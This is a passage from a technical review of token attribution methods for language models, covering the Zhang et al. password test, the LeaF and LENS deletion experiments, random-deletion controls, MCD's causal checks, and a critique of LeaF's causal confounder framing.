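The hardest published test of gradient scores on language models comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a message in a long, unrelated text, saying that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin". The prompt began with general instructions and ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they used each method to score every token of the prompt for its influence on the word "Yin".

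Only the instructions, the message and the question should matter. The *hit ratio* is the share of the total score that falls on those parts:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of instructions} + \text{score of message} + \text{score of question}}{\text{score of all tokens}} .$$

Besides gradient norm (the size of the gradient) and gradient times input, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods that don't rely on input gradients:

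- TokenSHAP estimates a token's average effect over random subsets of the prompt.
- TDD translates the model's internal states into predictions about words.
- AtMan changes the attention that the model gives to a token and records the effect.
- AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, predicts the effect of removing a token from the model's attention weights.

ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own proposal. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023:

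| Hit ratio in %, Llama-2-7B | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 |
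| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 |

The first row implies that about 75 tokens are relevant in each prompt. In 1,000-token prompts, the gradient norm of an average relevant token is about 1.6 times that of an average irrelevant one. In 4,000-token prompts, the ratio is only 1.2, and gradient times input does slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

Newer models gave similar results. At 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, gradient norm on Mistral-7B scored 10.2%, 3.2%, 2.4% and 1.2%, and gradient times input scored 13.6%, 3.3%, 2.3% and 1.8%. Giving every token an equal score would have yielded 7.2%, 2.4%, 1.4% and 0.7%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 followed the same pattern. Gradients did worse when answers were longer. When the password had several tokens, gradient norm on Llama-2-7B scored 8.39% at 1,000 tokens, barely above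 the 7.50% for equal scores. This matters for LeaF because a worked solution contains many tokens.

However, a low hit ratio doesn't necessarily mean a bad ranking. Suppose each of the 75 relevant tokens scores 3 and each of the other 925 scores 1. The ranking is perfect, but the hit ratio is 225/1,150, or about 20%. Small scores on many irrelevant tokens lower the hit ratio, and a gradient's length is almost never exactly zero. Getting the sign right also can't raise the hit ratio, since nothing in the prompt is meant to mislead the model.

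Zhang and colleagues report that the misplaced scores are concentrated on function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, and sentence and paragraph breaks. According to them, the methods give high scores to words that are prominent in the model's attention even when those words don't affect the answer. Their evidence for this pattern is a coloured map of one 1,000-token prompt, scored with AT2. It's plausible that gradient scores are misplaced in the same way, but the map doesn't show this. If they are, subtracting the teacher's scores from the student's would remove the error only to the extent that both models share it.

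The paper has some inconsistencies. It counts seven established methods in some places and six in others, probably because Attention Rollout appears in a chart but not in the tables. It gives the shortest text as 500 tokens when describing the experiment and as 100 when discussing the results. It defines gradient norm once with the root of the sum of squares and once with the sum of absolute values, an ambiguity that LeaF's formula shares. It also says the best earlier methods score below 5% on the longest prompts, but its table lists AT2 at 5.59% on Mistral-7B. These inconsistencies don't change the overall picture, but they make it hard to assess the claim that over half the score is misplaced even at 100 tokens.

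The proposed method came from a variation on the test. Zhang and colleagues put two contradictory passwords in one prompt and found that the model answered with the first. They then added a number to the second message's attention scores before the model converted them into weights. Increasing this number raised the probability of the second password from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched.

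ABO, short for Attention Bias Optimization, turns this into a way of scoring tokens. Each token $x_i$ gets an adjustable number $\alpha_i$, which is added to its attention scores in every layer. An optimizer then looks for values that make the target word likely while keeping most of the numbers low:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y_{\text{target}} \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

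where $\sigma$ squeezes each $\alpha_i$ into the range from 0 to 1. The final values are the scores. This takes 50 to 200 optimization steps per prompt, against one backward pass for a plain gradient, and the best hit ratio is still only 45%.

Zhang and colleagues call these scores causal by construction. The scores do come from intervening on the model, but the intervention *boosts* a token, and a word that would help if the model attended to it more isn't necessarily a word whose removal would hurt. Boosting may suit some reasoning errors better than deletion does. In 50 grade-school problems that a model had misread, Zhang and colleagues picked the neglected word by hand and boosted it, which corrected 45 of the answers. In one problem, the model had overlooked "remaining" in "25% of the remaining" students, an error that no deletion could have fixed. Because the words were picked by hand,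 the experiment doesn't test whether ABO can find them. One of the paper's extra examples also gives the same final answer, 605, before and after the supposed correction.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to LeaF. Looking up a password requires no reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues leave multi-step reasoning for future work. Most words in a mathematics problem matter, and the problems are also much shorter than these prompts.

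### Planted shortcuts, random weights and doctored gradients

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2021) tested whether attribution scores can reveal a shortcut, a word that a text classifier has learned to treat as a giveaway for the label. Nobody knows the shortcuts in ordinary data in advance, so the researchers planted some and checked whether each method ranked the planted words highest. They compared many configurations of four popular methods, and some that others had dismissed did better than the recommended ones. Small choices, such as how to reduce a gradient to one number, may therefore need testing for each new use. The password test continues this approach, with the planted text in the prompt instead of the training data.

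Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic requirement, that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. They compared explanations before and after randomizing either the layers in sequence until all the weights were random, or one layer at a time. The gradient of a linear function $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights and passes the test. Another of their tests compares explanations from a model trained on correct labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to models that locate objects in pictures.

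Plain gradients have mostly done well on these checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, the output of every method that left the gradients unmodified changed when the model's weights were randomized. Gradient times input has a weakness here because it multiplies the gradient by the input. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its map still shows the outline of a handwritten 3 when the model was trained on randomized data. In text, the same multiplication could give a token a high score just because its embedding has a large norm.

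*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the data, and that plain gradients and a modified version called guided backpropagation both pass once the tasks control for this. The weight test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but a score can depend on the weights and still predict the effect of deletion poorly. The test would be easy to run on LeaF by randomizing the student's weights, recomputing the flags and counting how many stay the same. If many did, the flags would reflect the text or the teacher more than anything the student had learned.

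A gradient can be almost unrelated to what a model does. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000a)$ to any loss changes the loss by at most 0.01 at any point, but can change its gradient by as much as 10. Wang and colleagues (2020) demonstrated something similar with real text models by merging a trained model with a second one that dominates the gradients but barely affects the predictions. Their demonstration shows that correct predictions don't guarantee informative gradients. It isn't evidence that the gradients of LeaF's students and teachers are misleading, because nobody has tampered with those models in this way.

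### Gradients as a shortlist

The best defence of LeaF's first step is that the gradient only has to rank enough of the right tokens near the top, even if it doesn't accurately predict the effect of removing each one. Gradients take little compute, and if one wrongly flags "the" or a comma, the deletion test only wastes a rerun.

Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this in a different experiment. They ranked the tokens of long question-answering prompts, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and measured accuracy. With Qwen3-14B, the results were:

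| Accuracy in % after deleting | 10% of tokens | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| Gradient times input | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

Ranking tokens by gradient norm made it possible to discard half of the prompt with hardly any loss, a much better result than expected from the hit ratios. Gradient ranking performed much worse than AT2 and ABO only when very few tokens remained.

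Even so, the experiment shows that gradients can identify which words matter. But LeaF has to tell harmful words from helpful ones, and both can have large gradients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared scores with the effects of removal more directly. For each example, they hid random sets of tokens from the model and recorded the probability it still gave its original answer. They also added up the scores of the tokens that remained visible. If the scores are good, the sums should rank the sets in the same order as the probabilities do. They measured this with the *linear datamodeling score*, which is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They also measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts of the input.

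This comparison included a method that scores tokens by the size of the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is close to a plausible reading of LeaF's formula. AT2 consistently beat it on both measures for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to each example, which needs at least 32 runs with tokens hidden to reach similar quality. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present these results in charts, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps.

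AT2 does this by learning how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Learning these weights takes about 64,000 runs of the model, using 2,000 examples with 32 sets of hidden tokens each. After that, scoring a new example is more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass. For a large enough collection of problems, AT2 therefore takes less time overall than computing gradients. But it doesn't solve the problem of duplicate cues, because it adds up the effects of separate tokens and ignores their interactions, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

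The comparison probably favors gradient size more than LeaF's task would. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute the answer the model gave, and the most influential words in a prompt will mostly support that answer, so it is reasonable to treat every large gradient as support. LeaF works with problems the student fails. If its loss measures the correct answer, some of the most influential words make that answer less likely, and the method's purpose is to find those words.

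Deletion tests also can't recover tokens that the gradient missed, because only shortlisted tokens are tested. The gradient is likely to miss both saturated distractors and duplicate cues. For students with one to three billion weights, it would be practical to measure how often this happens by deleting each token in turn from a few hundred failed problems and counting how many of the helpful deletions involve a token LeaF had flagged. Finding duplicate cues would require deleting tokens in pairs, and a 100-token problem has 4,950 pairs.

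## If removing a token fixes the answer, did the token cause the error?

A deletion test gives more direct evidence than a gradient, because the experimenter sees the student's answer without the token instead of extrapolating from a tiny change. If the student answers 185 to Oliver's problem with the word "smaller" and 190 without it, then the word's presence made the difference for this student and this wording.

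That is a real causal claim, but a narrow one. Perhaps "smaller" led the student to plan a subtraction. Or perhaps the student was close to undecided between two answers, and removing "Oliver" or a comma would also have changed its answer. In the second case, "smaller" is no more responsible for the error than any other word. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether other deletions from the same problem also change the answer.

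### LeaF's pilot experiment

LeaF's pilot doesn't include those other deletions. When Guo and colleagues removed the flagged tokens from the problems the student had failed, average accuracy rose by over 20% on mathematics and by more than 10% on programming. Accuracy on failed problems starts at zero, so the mathematics result probably means that the student solved more than a fifth of the problems it had failed once the tokens were removed.

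The appendix describing the pilot includes no control in which the student reads the same problems with random tokens removed. Guo and colleagues repeat both figures in their conference slides, also without this control. They later use random masking to compare students after training, but that comparison doesn't show whether removing random tokens would also have fixed the answers in the pilot.

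They evaluate their models with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. If the pilot did the same, rerunning an unchanged problem would give the same wrong answer each time, so lucky sampling can't explain the gain, but a lucky change of wording still can. If the student assigns a probability of 0.41 to the token that begins a wrong step and 0.40 to the one that begins the right step, almost any edit to the prompt could make the right token more likely.

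### How many errors would random deletions fix?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. It isn't an estimate of LeaF's error. Suppose that no problem contains a distractor, and that every small rewording, including a deletion, gives the student a fresh and independent chance. It solves half of the problems under 50% of rewordings and the other half under 10%. Out of 1,000 problems:

| | Problems | Failed at first | Fixed by one random deletion | Fixed by at least one of three |
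|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved under 50% of rewordings | 500 | 250 | 125 | 219 |
| Solved under 10% of rewordings | 500 | 450 | 45 | 122 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 170 (24%) | 341 (49%) |

A single random deletion "fixes" 24% of the failures, although no word misled the student. Trying three deletions and keeping any success fixes 49%. (That the first figure is close to LeaF's 20% is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

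The gain comes from looking only at failures. A random deletion would repair 170 of the problems the student got wrong and break 170 of the 300 it first solved, so accuracy over all 1,000 problems stays at 30%. An experiment restricted to the problems the student got wrong includes only the repairs. Rerunning the solved problems with their own flagged tokens removed would have been another useful check on the pilot.

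The number of tries also matters, because span pruning gives a problem with three flagged runs three chances to pass. It is unclear from the pilot's description whether the flagged tokens were removed all at once or one run at a time.

In the pilot, Guo and colleagues saw larger gains on problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME than on grade-school problems, which is some evidence against pure luck. Luck alone would have favoured the grade-school problems, as in the illustration, where a deletion fixes half of the failures in the easier group and only a tenth in the harder one. Guo and colleagues infer that complex problems contain more distracting patterns. However, AMC problems are multiple-choice with five options, so a student that changes its answer on one has a fair chance of picking the right option.

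Guo and colleagues also compared the wording of the student's solutions with reference solutions, using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The distribution of scores shifted after pruning, and they take this as a sign of better responses. This adds little to the accuracy result, because a solution that reaches the right answer will tend to share more words with a reference solution, whatever made it correct.

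### Deletions checked by repeated attempts

LENS, a later method from the same group, measures success rates instead of relying on a single answer. *Less Noise, More Voice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own graded attempts. The baseline, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem eight times, checks the final answers, and raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. When all eight fail, the model has no difference in scores to learn from. LENS tries to make such problems usable for training by deleting a few words.

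It uses neither a teacher nor, for choosing the words, a gradient. It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and scores each token $t_i$ of the prompt by the gap in log-probability:

$$S_i = \big|\log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\big| .$$

If the model being trained gives "smaller" a probability of 0.02 where it appears in Oliver's problem and the reference gives it 0.01, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. LENS removes the highest-scoring 1 to 5% of the tokens, which is one to five tokens in a 100-token problem.

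The score measures how training has changed the model's prediction of the problem's text, and it doesn't use the answer. The argument for it is that large departures from the reference are often a sign that the model has over-optimized or learned something spurious. But a word could easily score high without affecting the solution, or score low and still mislead the model. So nearly all the evidence that a token did harm has to come from deleting it.

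Most deletions don't fix the answer. In the LENS paper, Guo and colleagues report that success rates improve for only about 20% of prompts after the removal. Their introduction describes the same chart as showing a rise of over 20% in accuracy on previously failed problems. That rise is unlikely to be in percentage points, because each improved problem would then have to go from no successes to eight out of eight. The figure is probably either a share of prompts or a relative rise.

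LENS accepts a deletion only if the model's measured success rate is higher on the shortened prompt than on the original. It then replaces some of the failed attempts with successful ones from the shortened prompt, and trains the model to produce them in response to the original. This rule is a sensible way to collect successes, but a weak test of whether the deleted tokens caused the errors. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten and the deletion changes nothing. If eight attempts on the original prompt all fail, eight attempts on the shortened prompt will still include at least one success 57% of the time, and the rule will accept the deletion. An improvement in 20% of prompts, measured this way, could be mostly noise.

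The evidence that LENS improves training is solid. It beats GRPO by an average of 3.88 points on seven mathematics benchmarks across three models, or about 3.5 points when the two models in the appendix are included. On two of the benchmarks, LENS reaches GRPO's best accuracy in roughly 1.6 times fewer training steps, but each step takes 1.27 to 1.62 times as long, so the time saved is proportionally smaller than the reduction in steps.

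How much of this depends on choosing the right tokens? Appendix E of the LENS paper does include a random control. Its scores match those given elsewhere for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training method | Average accuracy in % | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.51 | |
| Random pruning | 32.14 | 1.63 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 32.39 | 1.88 |
| Resampling (extra attempts, no deletion) | 32.42 | 1.91 |
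| LENS | 33.43 | 2.92 |

Removing random tokens gives more than half of LENS's gain, and resampling, which gives the model extra attempts at the unaltered problem, gives about two thirds. That leaves about one point over resampling and 1.3 points over random pruning to attribute to the choice of tokens. The table has no error bars, and a point or two could easily be noise on the 2024 AIME, which has thirty problems. Still, LENS has the highest average and leads or ties on every benchmark.

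The arm in the gradient row removes the tokens with the *smallest* gradients and uses no teacher, so it doesn't test LeaF's score. The table also measures trained models, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the deleted tokens caused the original failures. But the table is the closest either paper comes to the comparison missing from LeaF's pilot, and random deletion does fairly well in it.

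### What else does a deletion change?

Removing a word shifts every later token, often breaks the grammar, and can change the problem itself. LeaF's check on the teacher's answer catches most deletions that change the correct answer, such as removing "twice".

Checking that the teacher still answers correctly doesn't rule out deletions that make the problem easier without changing its answer. For example, the answer to "What is the smallest odd prime number above 100?" is 101, but a small model might fail to recognize 101 as prime and answer 103. Without the word "prime", the answer is still 101, but finding it no longer requires testing whether a number is prime. Teacher and student both answer correctly, so "prime" satisfies LeaF's deletion condition, even though the word made the problem harder rather than distracting the student.

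In the LENS paper, Guo and colleagues argue that their deletions preserve meaning, partly because accuracy rises. They reason that if pruning had damaged the problem, the solutions would no longer match the recorded answer. But as the example about primes shows, a match only means that the *answer* survived. They also cite the similarity between the original and pruned prompts, measured by BERTScore, which exceeds 0.98 out of 1. Two texts that share at least 95% of their tokens should score high even when the missing word is "twice".

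They report that LENS mostly deletes formatting marks such as backslashes and dollar signs, stock words such as "Let" and "Given", and irrelevant entities. If deleting a dollar sign corrects an answer, the dollar sign is unlikely to have misled the model the way the small kiwis do. More likely, the model's answer was unstable, in which case a random deletion would often work as well.

### Inputs unlike the training data

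Deleting words also gives the model text of a kind that may be rare in its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, grant that for one fixed model, the change in input caused the change in output, because the experimenter changed nothing else. They object to how people interpret the result. Someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. But on inputs unlike anything in the training data, the output depends heavily on factors the data didn't determine, such as the model's random initial weights.

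Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a blank token, "MASK", and sees how the prediction changes. But the training data for this task never included MASK on its own, so the classifier's prediction for it is close to arbitrary. Two classifiers that agree on every real word could give different importance scores just because their predictions for MASK differ.

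Hase and colleagues then measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

- cutting the tokens out of the text, as LeaF's notation suggests it does
- replacing them with the blank token
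- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- blocking the model's attention to them
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible words that another model fills in

Since the removed tokens were the same each time, differences in accuracy reflect the method of removal. Blocking attention and using the blank token reduced accuracy the least. Cutting tokens out was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the blank token for BERT.

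Their remedy was to add, for every training example, a copy with the same label but at least half of its tokens removed at random. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between the methods of removal. LeaF's second stage similarly trains the student on shortened problems as well as full ones. But the pilot and the flagging come before that stage, when the student has not yet trained on shortened problems.

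These numbers probably overstate the problem for LeaF. Removing half of a short review is a much more drastic change than removing three tokens from a word problem, and the web text used to train language models contains many typos and missing words. Broken text should also generally make a problem harder, so a good share of the bias should cause LeaF to miss real distractors. Removing one may not correct the answer if the rest of the sentence no longer makes sense.

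In the same paper, Hase and colleagues gave each explanation method a limited number of runs, typically 1,000, to find the tokens whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence in its prediction. One method tried random sets of tokens and kept the best. With ordinary training, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the best random set lowered confidence by 87 points, compared with 34 for the tokens chosen by integrated gradients. Random search beat integrated gradients on all five datasets in the main comparison. The only method that consistently beat random search was another search, which changes a set step by step and keeps the improvements. Trying many deletions will find large effects even when the choice is random, so a large effect is poor evidence that the score used to pick the tokens is valid.

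### Tests that could single out the token

The easiest way to improve LeaF's pilot would be to add the control it lacks, which is to delete a random span of tokens of the same length as each flagged span, from the same problem, and compare how often the student recovers. With 1,000 failed problems and recovery rates near 25%, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about two percentage points, small enough to tell whether deleting flagged tokens works appreciably better than deleting random ones. The control takes one extra run of a small model per problem.

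Even if LeaF beat random deletion, that wouldn't quite show that the tokens it removed had caused the errors. A random run of tokens will often contain a number or a word like "twice", and removing it ruins the problem. LeaF's score tends to pick out tokens with small teacher gradients, which may be safer to remove whether or not they are distracting, so LeaF could do better just by causing less damage. A second control should delete random runs of tokens that have equally small teacher gradients but that the score doesn't flag.

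Repeated trials would show whether a fix lasts. Greedy decoding returns the same answer each time, so the trials need sampled answers or new versions of the problem with different names and numbers. In the illustration above, suppose the experimenter takes the 341 problems that one of three deletions fixed, keeps the deletion and changes the names. Only 36% would still be answered correctly. If the deletion had removed a real distractor, most of the fixes should survive a change of names. The second set of trials needs to be new because the trials used to select a deletion will overstate its effect.

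A neutral replacement, like the one in Qu and Gomes's control, avoids the changes in length and grammar that removing a token can cause. Automating this for arbitrary flagged tokens is harder, because each one needs a replacement written for it.

In *MCD*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) automate a version of it for models that read both text and images. Each prompt contains a few worked examples and a new question, and a smaller student learns to imitate how a large teacher uses the prompt. Li and colleagues pair each prompt with another that has the same layout, and take a substitute for every content token from the corresponding place in the other prompt. A question word replaces a question word, and an image patch replaces a patch from about the same position, so the length and layout stay the same.

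To choose candidates, MCD uses the teacher's gradient, but with its sign and direction. It slides each embedding from the substitute $b_j$ towards the original $e_j$ and measures how fast the teacher's own response becomes more likely. The quarter of the tokens with the highest scores, provided the scores are positive, become the proposed evidence. Li and colleagues state that this score doesn't by itself establish that the tokens determine the prediction, so they run the teacher on two more prompts:

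- The *keep-only* prompt has the proposed evidence and substitutes for every other content token. If the evidence is sufficient, the teacher's predictions should barely change.
- The *remove-only* prompt has substitutes for the evidence and leaves the other tokens in place. If the teacher depends on the evidence, its predictions should change a lot.

Li and colleagues measure both changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero for identical predictions and has a fixed maximum. They then subtract:

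$$c = d_{\text{remove}} - d_{\text{keep}} .$$

Suppose removing the evidence changes the predictions by 0.30 and keeping only the evidence changes them by 0.05. Then $c$ is 0.25, which is good support. If keeping only the evidence changes them by 0.28 instead, $c$ is 0.02. Removing the evidence still has a large effect, but the chosen tokens don't carry the information the teacher used, and the removal may just have garbled the prompt. MCD discards examples where $c$ isn't positive and uses the better half of the rest for its causal training.

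Li and colleagues tested the parts of this procedure by training students with and without them. The accuracies below are averages over four benchmarks and two model families:

| Training signal | Average accuracy in % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 60.91 |
| Random tokens instead of the gradient's choice | 62.26 |
| Gradient's choice, no check | 63.47 |
| Full method, but with unmatched substitutes | 63.85 |
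| Gradient's choice, keep-only check | 64.73 |
| Gradient's choice, remove-only check | 65.16 |
| Full method: both checks, matched substitutes | 66.34 |

Random tokens account for only a quarter of the gain over ordinary distillation, so the choice of tokens contributes more here than it seems to in LENS. The remove-only check, the closest to LeaF's deletion test, adds 1.7 points, and adding the keep-only check gives another 1.2. Accuracy after training only indirectly measures whether the evidence was causal, but the rows are in the order one would expect if the checks remove false candidates.

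MCD looks for tokens that *support* a good answer, and its keep-only prompt doesn't work for distractors. If "smaller" stays and substitutes replace the rest of Oliver's problem, there is nothing left to solve. The natural counterpart is to insert the suspected words into a similar problem that the student reliably solves, such as one about Maria's pears, and see whether the student starts to subtract the small pears. The benchmarks with added clauses do this with human-written sentences, and the same test could use the words LeaF flags. If removing a word changed the answer only by disturbing the prompt, inserting that word elsewhere should have no consistent effect. Insertion can also expose duplicate cues that single deletions miss.

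## Are the flagged tokens confounders in the causal sense?

If every control favoured LeaF and the words it flags did make the student fail, those words would be distractors. Guo and colleagues go further and call them confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Whether a word in a prompt can be a confounder depends on which two things it is supposed to affect.

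### Graphs, interventions and adjustment

Guo and colleagues take their framework from Judea Pearl. It uses causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph for the workbook whose subtraction chapter is full of remarks about the size of fruit, one arrow runs from the chapter to the remarks and another from the chapter to the subtractions. The remarks and the subtractions predict each other even though no arrow connects them.

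Pearl's do-operator distinguishes predicting $Y$ from $X$ from the effect of $X$ on $Y$. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to $x$. Setting $X$ removes every arrow into $X$ from the causal graph and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the publisher added size remarks to random problems, the remarks wouldn't make those problems require subtraction.

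Observations can sometimes reveal the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. This requires a set of variables $Z$ that $X$ doesn't affect and that blocks every "backdoor path", meaning every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow into $X$. Then

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z).$$

The formula compares cases that share the same value of $Z$, then averages the results using how common each value is overall. Here it is for an invented workbook of 400 problems:

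| Problems that need subtraction | With a size remark | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction chapter (100 problems) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Other chapters (300 problems) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 57 of 285 (20%) |
| Whole workbook | 57 of 75 (76%) | 93 of 325 (29%) |

The remark has no effect on the probability of subtraction, although it looks like strong evidence for subtraction across the whole workbook. After adjusting for the chapter, that probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 37.5% both with and without the remark.

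### LeaF's graph and its first equation

In LeaF's graph, $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the model's output, and $A$ is the set of confounding tokens, which is a subset of $X$. One arrow goes from $A$ to $X$ and another from $A$ to $Y$. Guo and colleagues write that when $A$ influences both, the observed distribution for a token $X_i$ becomes

$$P(Y \mid X_i = x) = \sum_a P(A = a \mid X_i = x)\, P(Y \mid A = a, X_i = x), \tag{1}$$

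and that this deviates from $P(Y \mid do(X_i))$.

Equation 1 is the law of total probability. It groups the cases where $X_i = x$ by the value of $A$ and weights each group by its share of those cases. The equation holds for any variables, whether or not there is confounding. It would hold even if $A$ were the weather on the day someone wrote the problem, so it can't be a sign of bias.

Any bias would come from the difference in weights, which are $P(A)$ in the adjusted formula and $P(A \mid X_i = x)$ in equation 1. The two formulas agree if $A$ and $X_i$ are independent, or if $A$ makes no difference to $Y$ once $X_i$ is known. Showing that they disagree would require estimating both sets of weights from many problems, and LeaF doesn't estimate either set.

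The graph is also hard to interpret because $A$ is part of $X$. If $X$ is the whole prompt, it determines $A$, so once $X is known, $A$ can't add any information about $Y$, even though the graph has an arrow from $A$ to $Y$. This violates Guo and colleagues' assumption that the data are "faithful" to the graph, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the graph's structure implies it. To avoid this, $X$ must mean the *rest* of the prompt, but then the arrow from $A$ to $X$ implies that the remark about small kiwis caused the other words of Oliver's problem. More likely, the problem's author had a plan that produced both.

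An arrow in a causal graph stands for a real effect, but the graph's caption describes masking $A$ as eliminating a spurious edge from $A$ to $Y$. If the remark about size makes the student answer 185, deleting the remark removes a cause of that answer. The remark could, however, confound the relation between *other* words and the answer. If size remarks mostly occur in problems about harvests, the student will do badly on those problems, and the word "harvest" will look harmful even if it isn't.

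### Three different success rates

Let $X = 1$ mean that a problem is about a harvest, and $A = 1$ that it contains a remark about size. Suppose 80% of harvest problems contain such a remark, compared with 50% of all problems. The student solves 30% of the harvest problems that contain the remark and 70% of those that don't. Suppose also that $A$ is the only confounder.

- The *observed* success rate on harvest problems is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.
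- The rate *adjusted* for $A$ is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. This is how often the student would succeed if someone set problems to be about harvests without changing how common the remarks are.
- The rate with $A$ always *removed* is 0.70.

The expression $P(Y \mid do(X_i))$ refers to the adjusted rate. Pruning aims for the rate with $A$ removed, which involves a second intervention, $do(A = 0)$. Changing the numbers shows that the two can come apart completely:

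| | Observed | Adjusted | $A$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Remarks equally common in all problems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Remarks help: 0.7 with, 0.3 without | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An improvement after deletion is no evidence of confounding. If the remarks are equally common everywhere, there is no confounding, yet removing them still raises the success rate by 20 points. Removing them makes the student worse when they help it, even though there is as much confounding as in the original example.

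The rate with $A$ removed is probably the more useful one for someone who wants the student to solve more problems. LeaF's pruning can be sensible even though its causal description is wrong.

### A fixed model has no hidden common cause

Confounding is a problem for researchers who can't set a variable themselves and have to rely on the values it happens to take. LeaF's experimenters control every word of the prompt. The student's output depends on its weights, the prompt and, if it samples its answers, some random numbers. Deleting a word doesn't change the weights, and the random numbers don't depend on the prompt. Whatever led the problem's author to write "smaller" can therefore affect the output only through the words of the prompt.

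Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this argument for prediction algorithms in general. They distinguish the features of a real object from the inputs that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change an input while the object stays as it is. The real features may be related in any way at all, since they reach the output only through the inputs. If the experimenter sets some inputs $X_T$ to the values $x_T$, the average output is

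$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})],$$

where $f$ is the algorithm and $X_{\bar T}$ are the remaining inputs. These keep their usual joint distribution, whatever the values of $x_T$.

Their example is an algorithm $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The average output is 1/2 overall and 1 when $x_2 = 1$, so $x_2$ seems to matter. A Shapley calculation that uses such averages gives $x_2$ a credit of 1/4 when both inputs are 1. If an experimenter sets $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the average output stays at 1/2 and the credit is zero, as it should be.

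Janzing and colleagues use this to criticise SHAP, a popular software package for attributing predictions to inputs. SHAP's original theory used averages over the cases that share the observed values, but its software approximated these with the simpler interventional average. They argue that the interventional average is the correct one, so attempts to improve the software by following the theory more closely were a mistake.

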